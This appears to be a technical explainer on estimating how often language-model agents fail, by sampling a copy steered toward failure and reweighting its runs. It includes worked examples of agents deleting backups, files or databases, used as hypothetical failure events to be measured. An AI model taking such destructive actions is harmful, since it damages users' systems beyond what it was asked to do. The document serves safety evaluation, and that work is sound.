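# Estimating how often a language-model agent fails by sampling from a steered copy and reweighting

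## Why rare agent failures are estimated by sampling from a different model

Importance sampling estimates a quantity under one probability distribution using samples from another. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have long used it to estimate how often rare events happen. In recent years, researchers have applied it to language models to estimate how often a model produces a particular bad result when the true rate may be one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Running the model and counting failures would take far too long at those rates. In the version suited to autonomous agents, the tester runs a modified copy of the model that fails often, then multiplies each failure by the probability that the original model would write the same text, divided by the probability that the copy would.

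A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 has a log-probability of about −1.61.

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues. A trajectory is one whole run, including the model's tokens and any tool outputs or user messages between them. The target model is the model whose failure rate is being estimated, together with its deployed prompt, scaffold and sampling settings. Changing the system prompt makes it a different target with a different rate. The failure event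 is a yes-or-no property of a trajectory, such as whether the agent deleted a production database. The tester has to write down this property before drawing any samples, because if the definition changes as transcripts come in, there is no single probability to estimate.

A failure rate of one in a million is negligible for one user. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million queries a day at that rate produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of a week without one is then below 0.1%. Agents make this worse because their mistakes change things outside the conversation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give deleted databases, stolen data and irreversible payments as examples. They also consider a future in which more than a billion users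 run agents continuously, where a one-in-a-billion failure would still happen many times. A developer who watched 3,000 test runs before release of an agent that fails once in a million runs would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure.

### What it costs to count failures

The obvious procedure is to run the target model N times and divide the number of failures by N. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo. If the true failure probability is μ, the standard error of the result, as a fraction of μ, is

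relative standard error = √( (1 − μ) / (μN) )

For small μ, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 observed failures. That means about 1 million runs at μ = 10⁻⁴, about 100 million at 10⁻⁶, and about 10¹¹ at 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues also give the last figure. At an assumed ten cents a run, the one-in-a-million case costs ten million dollars for one task and one kind of failure, and the runs have to be repeated whenever the developer changes the prompt.

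Showing that a failure rate is below some threshold takes fewer runs than measuring the rate, but still too many. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) say that any confidence that the rate is below ε requires at least 1/ε runs. In their example, if one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving for a car company, the company would have to drive at least that far to learn whether its car is worth deploying. The usual 95% bound requires about 3/ε runs, because N runs without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 3/N.

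### Reweighting runs from another model

Write τ for a trajectory, p(τ) for its probability under the target model, and F(τ) for the failure event, which equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is a sum over all possible trajectories:

μ = Σ p(τ) F(τ)

Now take a second model, the proposal model, which gives the same trajectory the probability q(τ). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

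μ = Σ q(τ) × [ p(τ) / q(τ) ] × F(τ)

This second sum is an average over runs of the proposal model. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(τ). The tester draws N trajectories from the proposal, gives each harmless run the value 0 and each failing run the value w(τ), and takes the mean of all N values:

estimate of μ = (1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ)

A model's probability for a long text is a product of thousands of numbers below one. Ten thousand tokens with a typical probability of one half multiply to about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, far below the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. In practice, the weight w(τ), which is the ratio of the target's probability to the proposal's, is therefore computed in logs. Its log is the sum, over the tokens the model generated, of the target's log-probability minus the proposal's. The probabilities of tool outputs cancel in the ratio if the tools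 respond the same way to both models.

The estimator is unbiased if q(τ) > 0 for every failing trajectory the target could produce and the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the runs used in the final mean. The proposal may give harmless trajectories zero probability. If it gives zero probability to some of the target's failures, the estimate converges to μ minus the probability of those failures, and the tester cannot detect this from the sampled runs. Unbiased means only that the estimate would equal μ on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A single estimate may still be unlikely to be close to μ, which is the main difficulty of the method.

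The ideal proposal produces only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the target model, so q(τ) = p(τ)F(τ)/μ. Every run then fails and has weight exactly μ, so a single run gives the failure rate with no variance. This proposal is the target model conditional on its own failure, and it can't be used in practice because its formula contains μ, the quantity being estimated. One could sample from it by running the target and discarding every harmless run, but that takes an average of 1/μ runs per failure, no fewer than sampling the target directly. The ideal proposal does show that a good proposal should raise the probability of every failing trajectory by about the same factor.

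Suppose a developer will release a coding agent only if it deletes files outside its working directory in fewer than one in 5,000 runs of a certain task. The true rate, unknown to the developer, is 10⁻⁴, half the limit. If the developer runs the target model itself 400 times, the full budget, there is a 96% chance of seeing no deletions. But seeing none in 400 runs only rules out rates above 0.75% (at 95% confidence), about 37 times the limit, so the developer still can't tell whether the agent meets it.

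Suppose the developer has a proposal model that deletes files in one run out of five, and that makes every failing run more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has weight 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. In 400 runs about 80 fail, and the estimate is 80 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ / 400 = 10⁻⁴. Its relative standard error is √(0.8 / (0.2 × 400)), or 10%. The limit is ten standard errors above the estimate, so the developer can release the agent. Naive Monte Carlo would need 2,500 times as many runs for the same precision.

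### Scarce failures and uneven weights

That example is generous in one respect: all its failures weigh the same. Real proposals do not behave so well, and Yang and colleagues separate the resulting variance into two parts. Let r be the proposal's own failure rate. Let p_F(τ) = p(τ)/μ be the target's distribution over failing trajectories only, and q_F(τ) = q(τ)/r the proposal's. The weight of a failing run is then

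w(τ) = (μ / r) × p_F(τ) / q_F(τ)

The factor μ/r is common to all failures. The remaining ratio varies from one failure to another, and it measures how far the proposal's preferences among failures depart from the target's. Squaring the weights and averaging over the proposal's runs gives

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

where χ² is the average of (p_F/q_F − 1)² over the proposal's failures, and equals zero when the two distributions agree. Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. Naive Monte Carlo is the special case in which the proposal is the target itself, so that r = μ, there is no dispersion, and scarcity is enormous.

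The agent from earlier that deletes files might do so in two ways, by running a shell command directly or by writing and running a cleanup script. Under the target, each has probability 5 × 10⁻⁵. The developer built the proposal from examples of shell commands, and it deletes files by shell command in 19.9% of runs and by script in 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is still 20%.

| Proposal for a target failure rate of 10⁻⁴ | Failure rate r | Scarcity term | Dispersion term | Runs for 10% error |
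|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| Both ways of failing raised equally | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| Shell command raised far more than script | 0.2 | 4 | 246 | about 25,000 |
| Both raised equally, but less | 0.02 | 49 | 0 | 4,900 |

In the bottom row of the table, the lopsided proposal fails ten times as often as the mild one but needs five times as many runs. If the developer does only 400 runs with it, the result is worse than the table suggests. In two cases out of three, no script deletion occurs. The shell deletions that do occur all have weights of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the weights show no sign of a problem, yet the estimate comes out near 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. In the remaining cases, a script deletion occurs with a weight of 0.05. Just one adds 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate and pushes it well above the true value. These errors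 cancel when averaged over many repetitions, because the estimator is unbiased, but a developer who runs the exercise once will probably underestimate the risk.

Nearly every choice in building a proposal involves a tradeoff between the two terms. Pushing a model harder toward failure raises r, but as Yang and colleagues describe, it also tends to concentrate probability on a small set of easily discovered trajectories. Long trajectories make the weights harder to control because each weight multiplies one ratio per token. Small disagreements between the models at each step can therefore produce a very large spread in the weights, even when the disagreements concern wording unrelated to the failure.

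Both terms have r in the denominator, so a proposal that fails more often reduces both if it preserves the target's relative probabilities of different failures. With even weights, raising r from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the runs needed for a 10% error from 400 to about 11, whereas the number of runs that uneven weights can add has no upper limit. There is therefore little reason to want an agent that fails nearly every time. A failure rate of one run in five, or even one in fifty, is enough if the failures resemble the target's. Testers usually measure the unevenness by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. This is computed only from failures that occurred, so it can't reveal the ones the sample missed, as the shell-command example shows.

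### Random tasks and random outputs

So far μ has been the failure rate on one fixed task, where the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. A deployed agent receives many tasks, and its overall failure rate is the average of its rates on each, weighted by how often each task arrives. An overall rate of 10⁻⁶ could come from an agent that fails at that rate on every task, or from one that fails once in a thousand runs on one task in a thousand and never on the rest. These two agents need different remedies, and an estimate made on an ordinary task would miss the second agent's failures.

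Importance sampling can reweight either a model's outputs or its inputs. Yang et al. and Angell et al. hold the input fixed and reweight the outputs. One can instead keep the model unchanged and sample unusual inputs, reducing each one's weight according to how much rarer it is in deployment. In jailbreaking and red teaming, testers also search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but this shows only that a failure is possible, without estimating how often it occurs.

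Uesato and colleagues worked out what happens when the tester controls only some of the randomness. In their setting the tester chooses the starting condition x, such as the shape of a track, while everything random in the agent and its surroundings afterwards is neither visible nor controllable. Let f(x) be the probability of failure from x. The quantity to minimise is the sum over x of p(x)² f(x) / q(x), and the minimum is at

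q(x) proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

Because of the square root, a condition from which the agent fails once in a hundred runs should get a tenth as much extra sampling as one from which it always fails, rather than the hundredth that the perfect proposal for a fully controlled problem might give it. This is because failures from the less dangerous condition are harder to predict and need more runs to average out. If the failure probability f(x) is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing and the best proposal is again the zero-variance one.

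A language-model agent's token draws have known probabilities, so they can be reweighted. But changing the model cannot control the randomness that comes from a human user or a live website that sometimes times out, so some variance will remain under even the best proposal. This follows from the formula, but the experiments of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues do not test it, since both used text generation without tools.

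### From simulated traffic to language models

Testers of autonomous vehicles faced the same problem earlier, because serious accidents are too rare and too dangerous to wait for on real roads. In 2018 O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated about two kilometres of a Californian highway with six vehicles, one of them under test. They learned a distribution of ordinary driving behaviour from recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to search for a distribution of positions, speeds and driving styles that produced more dangerous encounters. The method runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous fraction, refits the sampling distribution to those, and repeats with a stricter standard of danger. This produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as naive sampling.

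That procedure relies on a graded score, in this case the shortest time to collision, to measure how close each run came to failure. Whether an agent deleted a database is a yes-or-no outcome, with no built-in measure of near misses. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had the same problem with agents that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid agent fell in about one episode in 110,000, so even a test as long as its training could show no falls.

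Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the finished one, and the developers already have the records from training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these records to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, and used its predictions to choose starting conditions for the finished agent. They then measured how many episodes it took to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Driving took 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for naive Monte Carlo (14 times fewer), and the humanoid took 15,000, compared with 510,000 (34 times fewer). The reduction was larger for finding a single failure, which in the median case took 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the rate takes more episodes because it requires sampling all of the agent's weak spots in reasonable proportion, while finding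 a failure requires only one.

The reduction in testing made a practical difference when the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. By the end of naive testing, 36 of them had never failed, so it could not rank them, and the guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one naive testing picked. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor has no examples to learn from if the finished agent fails in ways that its predecessors never did. They suggest also running naive sampling and using its estimate whenever it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Their method changes the starting conditions and leaves the agent itself unchanged, so only the idea of learning from a less reliable version carries over to a modified language model.

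Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought the problem to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their models had only one, two or four layers and ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so the only randomness was in the input. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. A failure meant that the model's next token was a particular target token. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured using about four billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls.

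Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods used importance sampling over inputs, one treating each input position separately and the other searching over whole strings. Both beat naive sampling and the other two methods, which fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate into its tail. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the whole-string search on the larger ones, presumably because larger models respond to combinations of tokens. They still thought extrapolation was more promising, because importance sampling can only weigh failures that it produces. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

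It is unclear how much of this transfers to agents. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC calls the single-token setting unrealistic because a filter could block the token, and names long generation and interaction with the outside world as the behaviour people worry about. Work since then has moved to the model's outputs. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful replies to a fixed query and reweight them. Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune the copy, on sequences of up to 50 tokens, and report estimates for events as rare as 10⁻⁹. These are still single replies and short strings of text. The reweighting identity holds for an agent's trajectory of any length, but the measured savings may not carry over.

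Rare events can also be estimated without a second model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of rare regions in a model's internal activations. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, pausing at intervals to shift the sampling budget toward unfinished texts that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency than naive Monte Carlo on safety-related tasks. Doing this with an agent would mean copying its working environment, including files and open connections, each time a run that looks likely to fail is branched.

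## Scoring a trajectory with chat templates and tool outputs

An agent's run is a series of calls to the model. For call t, the scaffold assembles a prompt cₜ from the system prompt, the task and the events so far. The model generates the tokens aₜ in response, and a tool output or user message eₜ comes back. The probability of the whole run under the target model is then a product over calls:

p(τ) = Πₜ p(aₜ | cₜ) × E(eₜ | hₜ)

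Here hₜ stands for everything that happened up to the end of response aₜ, and E(eₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the environment (the tools, websites and users) answers with eₜ. The probability under the proposal model has the same form, with q in place of p and c′ₜ in place of cₜ, since the proposal's prompts may contain an extra instruction. If the environment reacts to the same events in the same way whichever model is running, its factors are identical in both products and cancel in the ratio. The log weight is

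log w(τ) = Σₜ [ log p(aₜ | cₜ) − log q(aₜ | c′ₜ) ]

The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely any tool output was. Suppose the proposal chooses a certain download command with probability 0.2, the target chooses it with probability 0.01, and the server times out with probability 0.05. A run with a timeout has probability 0.2 × 0.05 under the proposal and 0.01 × 0.05 under the target. The timeout rate cancels when we divide the target's probability by the proposal's, so the ratio is 0.05 whether or not the server times out.

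User messages cancel in the same way. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, in which a user simulator (a model that writes what a user might say next) produces the user messages u₁, u₂ and so on:

w = Πₜ p(aₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ) / q(aₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ)

They propose this as future work and did not test it. Because they had limited computing power, they only tested single replies from models that do not write out reasoning first. The formula estimates how often the target fails with simulated users, so how well the estimate applies to real users depends on how realistic the simulator is.

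### When the environment does not cancel

The environment's factors cancel only if its responses depend on nothing except the events in hₜ. Several common ways of testing agents break this condition. The cases below follow from the formula, not from experiments.

Many agent tests use a language model to play the user or imitate a tool. If that model can read the agent's system prompt, it also reads whatever the tester added to make the proposal fail. Suppose the added line tells the agent to skip confirmations, and the simulated user says "go ahead" with probability 0.6 after reading it and 0.1 otherwise. Every run that contains this reply gets a weight six times too high. The simplest fix is to show the simulator only what a real user would see. Alternatively, the tester can score the simulator's replies with and without the added line and include the ratio of the two probabilities in the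 weight.

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own prompt. If one server handles all the sessions, the sub-agent also runs on the proposal model, and the probability of its report no longer cancels in the weight. The tester can keep sub-agents on the target model so that these probabilities cancel, but failures inside the sub-agents then stay as rare as before. To make those failures more common, the tester has to run the sub-agents on the proposal and add their log-ratios to the sum. The same applies to any call in which the model summarises its own earlier work.

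Runs that share a database, a cache or a memory file affect one another. If the proposal deletes a test database in run 12 and nobody restores it, later runs have nothing to delete, so they count as harmless and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate can also come out too high, because notes that the proposal leaves in a shared memory file may encourage later runs to misbehave in ways that the target's own notes would not. Restoring a snapshot of the environment before every run prevents both errors. If the deployed agent keeps memory between sessions, the snapshot should contain memory from the target's ordinary use.

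Some tool outputs depend on how long the model takes to write, because logins expire, background jobs finish and prices change in the meantime. A steered model may generate more slowly because steering runs extra code at every token. If the deployed agent takes 20 seconds to reply and the proposal takes 60, the proposal will find more expired logins, and reweighting by the log-probabilities doesn't correct for this. A simulated clock that advances by a fixed amount per generated token gives the same tokens the same timing under both models.

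### The scoring procedure

1. During each run of the proposal, store the token IDs (the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary) of the prompt and the response for every model call, including the calls of any sub-agent that runs on the proposal.
2. For each call, build the prompt that the deployed scaffold would have sent to the target after the same events, without the proposal's extra instruction.
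3. Append the stored response tokens to that prompt, run the target over the result, and read off the probability of each response token at the deployed sampling settings.
4. Do the same with the proposal, using the prompt and the sampling settings it really had.
5. Subtract the proposal's log-probability from the target's for each response token, and add up the differences over all calls.
6. Check that the number of tokens in the sum equals the number of response tokens in storage.

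The sum should include every token the model sampled, whether or not a user would see it. That includes the reasoning, the markers around a tool call, and the end-of-turn token. The end-of-turn token is easy to miss because engines often strip it from the text they return, but it can be the only difference at a step between an agent that stops to ask permission and one that carries on. The chat template, which is the code that turns a list of messages into a single prompt, adds role headers, line breaks, and sometimes the marker that opens the reasoning. The model did not sample these, so they count as context. The stored token IDs settle unclear cases, because the model sampled only those in the response.

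Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning have had to work out the same rules. In their systems, an inference engine (software built to generate text quickly) produces the runs, and a separate trainer recomputes the token probabilities to adjust the model. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a Linux shell over up to 300 tool calls, and their trainer uses tool output only as context. *Polar* (2026) describes a training system that copies generated tokens directly from the engine's response, takes the tokens between them from the prompt, and marks only the generated tokens for training.

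Reasoning needs particular care because the judge that decides whether a run failed may look only at the final answer or action. Angell and colleagues also give an untested formula for this case. Write z for the reasoning and y for the answer to a prompt c:

estimate of μ = (1/N) × Σ [ p(zᵢ, yᵢ | c) / q(zᵢ, yᵢ | c) ] × F(yᵢ)

The weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, even though F depends only on the answer. A weight for the answer alone would need p(y | c), which is infeasible to compute because it sums over every chain of reasoning that could lead to y. The joint weight has the right average, but differences in how the two models phrase their reasoning add noise.

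If a tester scores only the answer tokens and leaves out the reasoning tokens, the estimate is the failure rate of a hybrid in which the proposal does the reasoning and the target writes the answer. Suppose the target's reasoning ends with a plan to delete the files in 1 run out of 10,000, the proposal's does so in 1 run out of 5, and both models always carry out their plans. The answer tokens then have equal probability under both models, so every weight is 1, and the estimate is 0.2 when the true rate is 10⁻⁴.

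### The prompt each call really had

Joining all the calls into one transcript and scoring it in a single pass works only if each prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and response, and often it doesn't. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, built a system for training agents inside the same scaffolds that run them in deployment. They found that the template for Alibaba's Qwen models can remove an earlier reasoning marker. Scaffolds also replace long histories with summaries and start separate histories for sub-agents. When the researchers merged calls only where the tokens matched exactly, 36% of their coding agent's runs remained a single sequence, and the average run split into 2.4 sequences.

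Scoring such a run as one transcript conditions the models on text that was no longer in their prompts. Suppose the agent reasons in its first call that it will delete the old backups if the disk is full, and the template drops this reasoning before the third call. The joined transcript still contains the plan, so the target might give the deletion command a probability of 0.5. In the actual prompt for that call, the probability might be 0.01. The joined transcript then makes the target's factor 50 times too large. The proposal's factor is also wrong, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

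Scoring each call against its own prompt requires processing the early part of the history repeatedly. In a run of 50 calls that each add the same amount of text, the model processes about 25 times as many tokens as in a single pass. Merging calls whose tokens match exactly, as He and colleagues do, avoids much of this repetition without changing any probability.

Some training systems save more computation by altering the prompt. If a later prompt contains the same text as an earlier response but splits it into different tokens, they put the originally sampled tokens back in. Yang, Shi and colleagues do this in *T1*. An objection from He and colleagues is that the model generated its next response after the prompt it received, not the altered one. The effect on training may be small, but an importance weight needs the probability with which the proposal drew its tokens, so the tester should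 keep the prompt the model received.

If the proposal differs from the target only in its weights or activations, cₜ and c′ₜ are the same and the stored prompt can be used for both. If the proposal has an extra instruction, the tester has to rebuild the target's prompt, and deleting the instruction may not be enough. Some templates insert a default system message when none is given, so the target's prompt may contain one that the proposal's lacks. A scaffold that summarises the history once it passes a length limit may also do so one call earlier for the proposal, because its prompts are longer, while the target would still have its full history after the same events. Leaving the instruction out of the length count prevents the early summary.

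### Why re-tokenised text gives the wrong probability

A tokeniser splits a given text into tokens in one standard way, but a model can generate the same text as a different sequence of tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, a model wrote "having" as *h* and *aving*, and the tokeniser later split it into *hav* and *ing*. A language model gives these two sequences different probabilities. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the Agent Lightning team on the blog of the inference engine vLLM, calls this problem "retokenization drift".

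The worst error comes from storing the proposal's log-probabilities during generation and later scoring re-tokenised text under the target. Suppose the proposal drew the unusual split, and both models give that split a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the standard split 0.3. The correct ratio is 1, but the tester divides 0.3 by 10⁻⁴ and makes the weight 3,000 times too large. Re-tokenising for both models does less harm but is still incorrect, because the denominator is then the probability of tokens that the proposal did not draw.

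Unusual token splits are rare. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, re-encoded the answers of four open models to arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. Most of the changes merged separate tokens. If the 0.08% rate for short mathematics answers also held for agents, a run with 10,000 generated tokens would contain about eight changed tokens. Even one changed token can make the run's weight badly wrong if its error is as large as the one above.

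Scaffolds can also change the text itself, and no tokeniser can recover the sampled tokens from the altered text. Many scaffolds extract a tool call from the response and rewrite it in a standard format, which can alter spaces and punctuation. Dong and Qin constructed nine such cases, and the text changed in all of them. Reapplying a chat template to a conversation changed the text in four of their six cases.

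Training systems increasingly avoid the problem by keeping token IDs throughout. The research organisation LMSYS (2026) calls this principle "token-in, token-out", meaning that the trainer evaluates exactly the sequence that the engine consumed and produced. *AT²PO* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, attributes instability in an earlier pipeline mainly to re-tokenisation, and its training code keeps the sampled IDs. vLLM's server can return the IDs of both prompt and response on request. *ProRL Agent* (2026) stores IDs and log-probabilities during generation, carries earlier responses forward as tokens, and tokenises only new messages such as tool outputs. A tester should carry responses forward as tokens only if the deployed scaffold does so too. If the scaffold sends text and re-tokenises the history before each call, the target's prompts should contain the re-tokenised history.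 In both cases, the response being scored keeps its sampled tokens.

### Temperature and top-p

Most deployed agents adjust the model's raw probabilities before sampling. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95, then discards the others and rescales.

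These settings are part of the target's definition because they change how often the agent fails. Suppose that at some step, at temperature 1.0, the agent takes a safe option with probability 0.99 and a risky one with probability 0.01. At temperature 0.7, the risky option's probability is about 0.0014. If a failure requires three such choices, its rate falls from one in a million to about three in a billion. Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, so their estimates apply to the models at that setting.

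The proposal may use different sampling settings, as long as the weight uses the probabilities the proposal actually sampled from. Running it without top-p is safer, because top-p gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. A later section covers the consequences.

Inference engines do not always report the probabilities they sampled from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists top-p sampling and processed log-probabilities among the ways a reported probability can differ from the one used to sample the token. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that a version of vLLM could not return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, and they patched it to do so. If top-p keeps 99% of the probability at a typical step, rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities adds about 0.01 to each sampled token's log-probability,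 or about 50 in total over 5,000 tokens. Including the rescaling for one model but not the other would then make the weight wrong by a factor of more than 10²¹.

Computing a token's adjusted probability requires the probabilities of the other tokens at that step, as well as that of the token the model chose. A tester who runs the models directly has the other tokens' probabilities, but commercial interfaces often don't provide them, which limits what the method can do.

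### A three-turn shell agent

Suppose an agent must free disk space on a server, and it fails if it deletes anything in the backup directory. The proposal is the same model with one line added to its system prompt, telling it to finish as fast as possible. In one run it checks the disk usage, searches for large files, deletes the backups and ends its turn. Its three responses total 160 tokens.

| Call | What the agent does | Target log-probability | Proposal log-probability | Difference | Weight so far |
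|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks disk usage | −12.0 | −11.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Searches for large files | −20.3 | −17.0 | −3.3 | 0.022 |
| 3 | Deletes the backups and ends its turn | −15.2 | −8.6 | −6.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | −47.5 | −37.1 | −10.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The target is about 33,000 times less likely than the proposal to produce these responses in this environment. Almost two-thirds of the log weight comes from the last call. If this were the only failure in 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸.

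The weight can be wrong if the tester's script also scores the tool outputs. Neither model wrote the file listing returned by the second call, but each assigns it a probability, and the line added to the proposal's prompt changes the probability the proposal assigns. If the target's total log-probability for the tool outputs is 4 lower than the proposal's, the log weight becomes −14.4 and the weight 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 55 times too small. Tool outputs are often much longer than the commands that produce them, so an error of 4 in the log weight is easy to reach.

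A small error on every generated token does little harm in a run this short. If the target's log-probabilities were all off by 0.001, the log weight would change by 0.16 and the weight by about 17%. In a run of 5,000 generated tokens, the same error changes the log weight by 5 and the weight by a factor of 148. A true weight of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would be computed as 4.5 × 10⁻³ or 2 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the direction of the error.

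### Numerical differences between engines

Errors of this size occur even when the tester follows every rule above, because two programs that load the same weights do not compute exactly the same probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the differences to numerical precision, to the low-level arithmetic routines, and to the order in which they add numbers. This order can vary with the number of requests the engine processes together, and it affects the total because computers round the result of each addition. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones process the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this turns a rounding error into a significant change in the output. For certain tokens, Yao and colleagues saw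 vLLM give a probability of 1 where the training program gave 0 with the same weights.

While training *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues measured the average absolute gap per token between the generating engine's log-probabilities and the trainer's. The gap was 0.021 without their corrections, and 0.013 when they trained on the exact sampled tokens and replayed the engine's choice of sub-networks. The measured gap includes the effect of one training update, so the purely numerical part is smaller. Even so, 0.013 is 13 times the error in the example above.

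How much the gaps distort a weight depends on whether they have the same sign. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, gaps with an average size of 0.013 would typically shift the log weight by about 1.6 over 10,000 tokens, which changes the weight by a factor of five. If they all had the same sign, the shift would be 130. Yang, Shi and colleagues say that the gaps accumulate along a run and do not cancel, but an average of absolute values can't show this. Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and found that the numerical part of the gap acted as a nearly constant bias during training. If the same holds for scoring, drawing more runs on the same engines will not remove the bias.

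The corrections used in training are not enough for estimation. They usually multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities for that token alone. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this ratio corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not the probability of reaching that text. A trajectory weight multiplies the ratios for all the tokens, so a gap between the engines that is tolerable in training may still make an estimate badly wrong.

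One way to reduce numerical noise in the weights is to ignore the log-probabilities stored during generation and score both models in the same engine, with the same precision and batch size. The target and proposal are nearly the same network, so many of their rounding errors should be similar and cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, though nobody has measured how well this works for steered models. The denominator then only approximates the probability with which the proposal drew its tokens. Using the stored log-probabilities in the denominator instead, if they are accurate, gives an unbiased estimate for the target as the scoring engine computes it, but all the numerical noise goes into the weights.

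The tester can measure that noise by switching off the steering and removing the extra instruction, which makes the proposal identical to the target. Every log weight should then be zero, so any nonzero log weight after generating in one engine and scoring in another is accumulated error. The test runs should be as long as the real ones. This test also detects re-tokenised responses and mismatched sampling settings if they affect only one side of the ratio. When both models run in the same engine, it misses wrongly scored tool output because identical models give that text identical probabilities, but the token count in step 6 of the procedure catches this error.

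## Keeping the weights usable over long runs

Even when every log-probability is exact, the weights spread out as runs get longer, because each weight is a product of one ratio per generated token. If the target gives a token probability 0.50 and the proposal gives it 0.55, the ratio is 0.91, and a reader of the text would not notice the difference. Over a thousand such tokens, some ratios are above one and some below, and how far their product drifts depends on chance.

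The effective sample size, which measures how uneven the weights are, is computed as:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The ESS is N if all N weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. Dividing the ESS by N gives the effective share. Over many runs, this share approaches 1/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight, because the weights average 1 over all the proposal's runs.

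In a simple model, the effective share falls exponentially with run length. Suppose the log ratios of the L generated tokens are independent and each has variance s² over the proposal's runs. The log weight then has variance Ls² and is roughly normal for large L, so the weight is roughly log-normal. Under this approximation, since the weights must average one, the mean log weight is −Ls²/2 and the effective share is e^(−Ls²). The table uses s² = 0.01, so a typical ratio is about 10% away from one.

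| Generated tokens | Variance of log weight | Median weight | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | practically nil (about 10⁻⁴³) |

At 1,000 tokens, about one run in 1,300 holds half of the total weight. At 10,000 tokens, about one run in 10²³ does, so a tester would see only tiny weights, and their sum would be far below its expected value.

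Real log ratios are not independent or equally variable. Both models are nearly certain of many tokens in an agent's output, such as a file path copied from earlier text, so the ratios for those tokens stay close to one. A steered model may also write in a different tone throughout, which makes the ratios correlated. But the exponential decline does not depend on the log-normal model. If the average squared ratio at the next token is at least 1 + c whatever text precedes it, the effective share is at most (1 + c)^(−L). With c = 0.01, this gives the same 37% at 100 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000.

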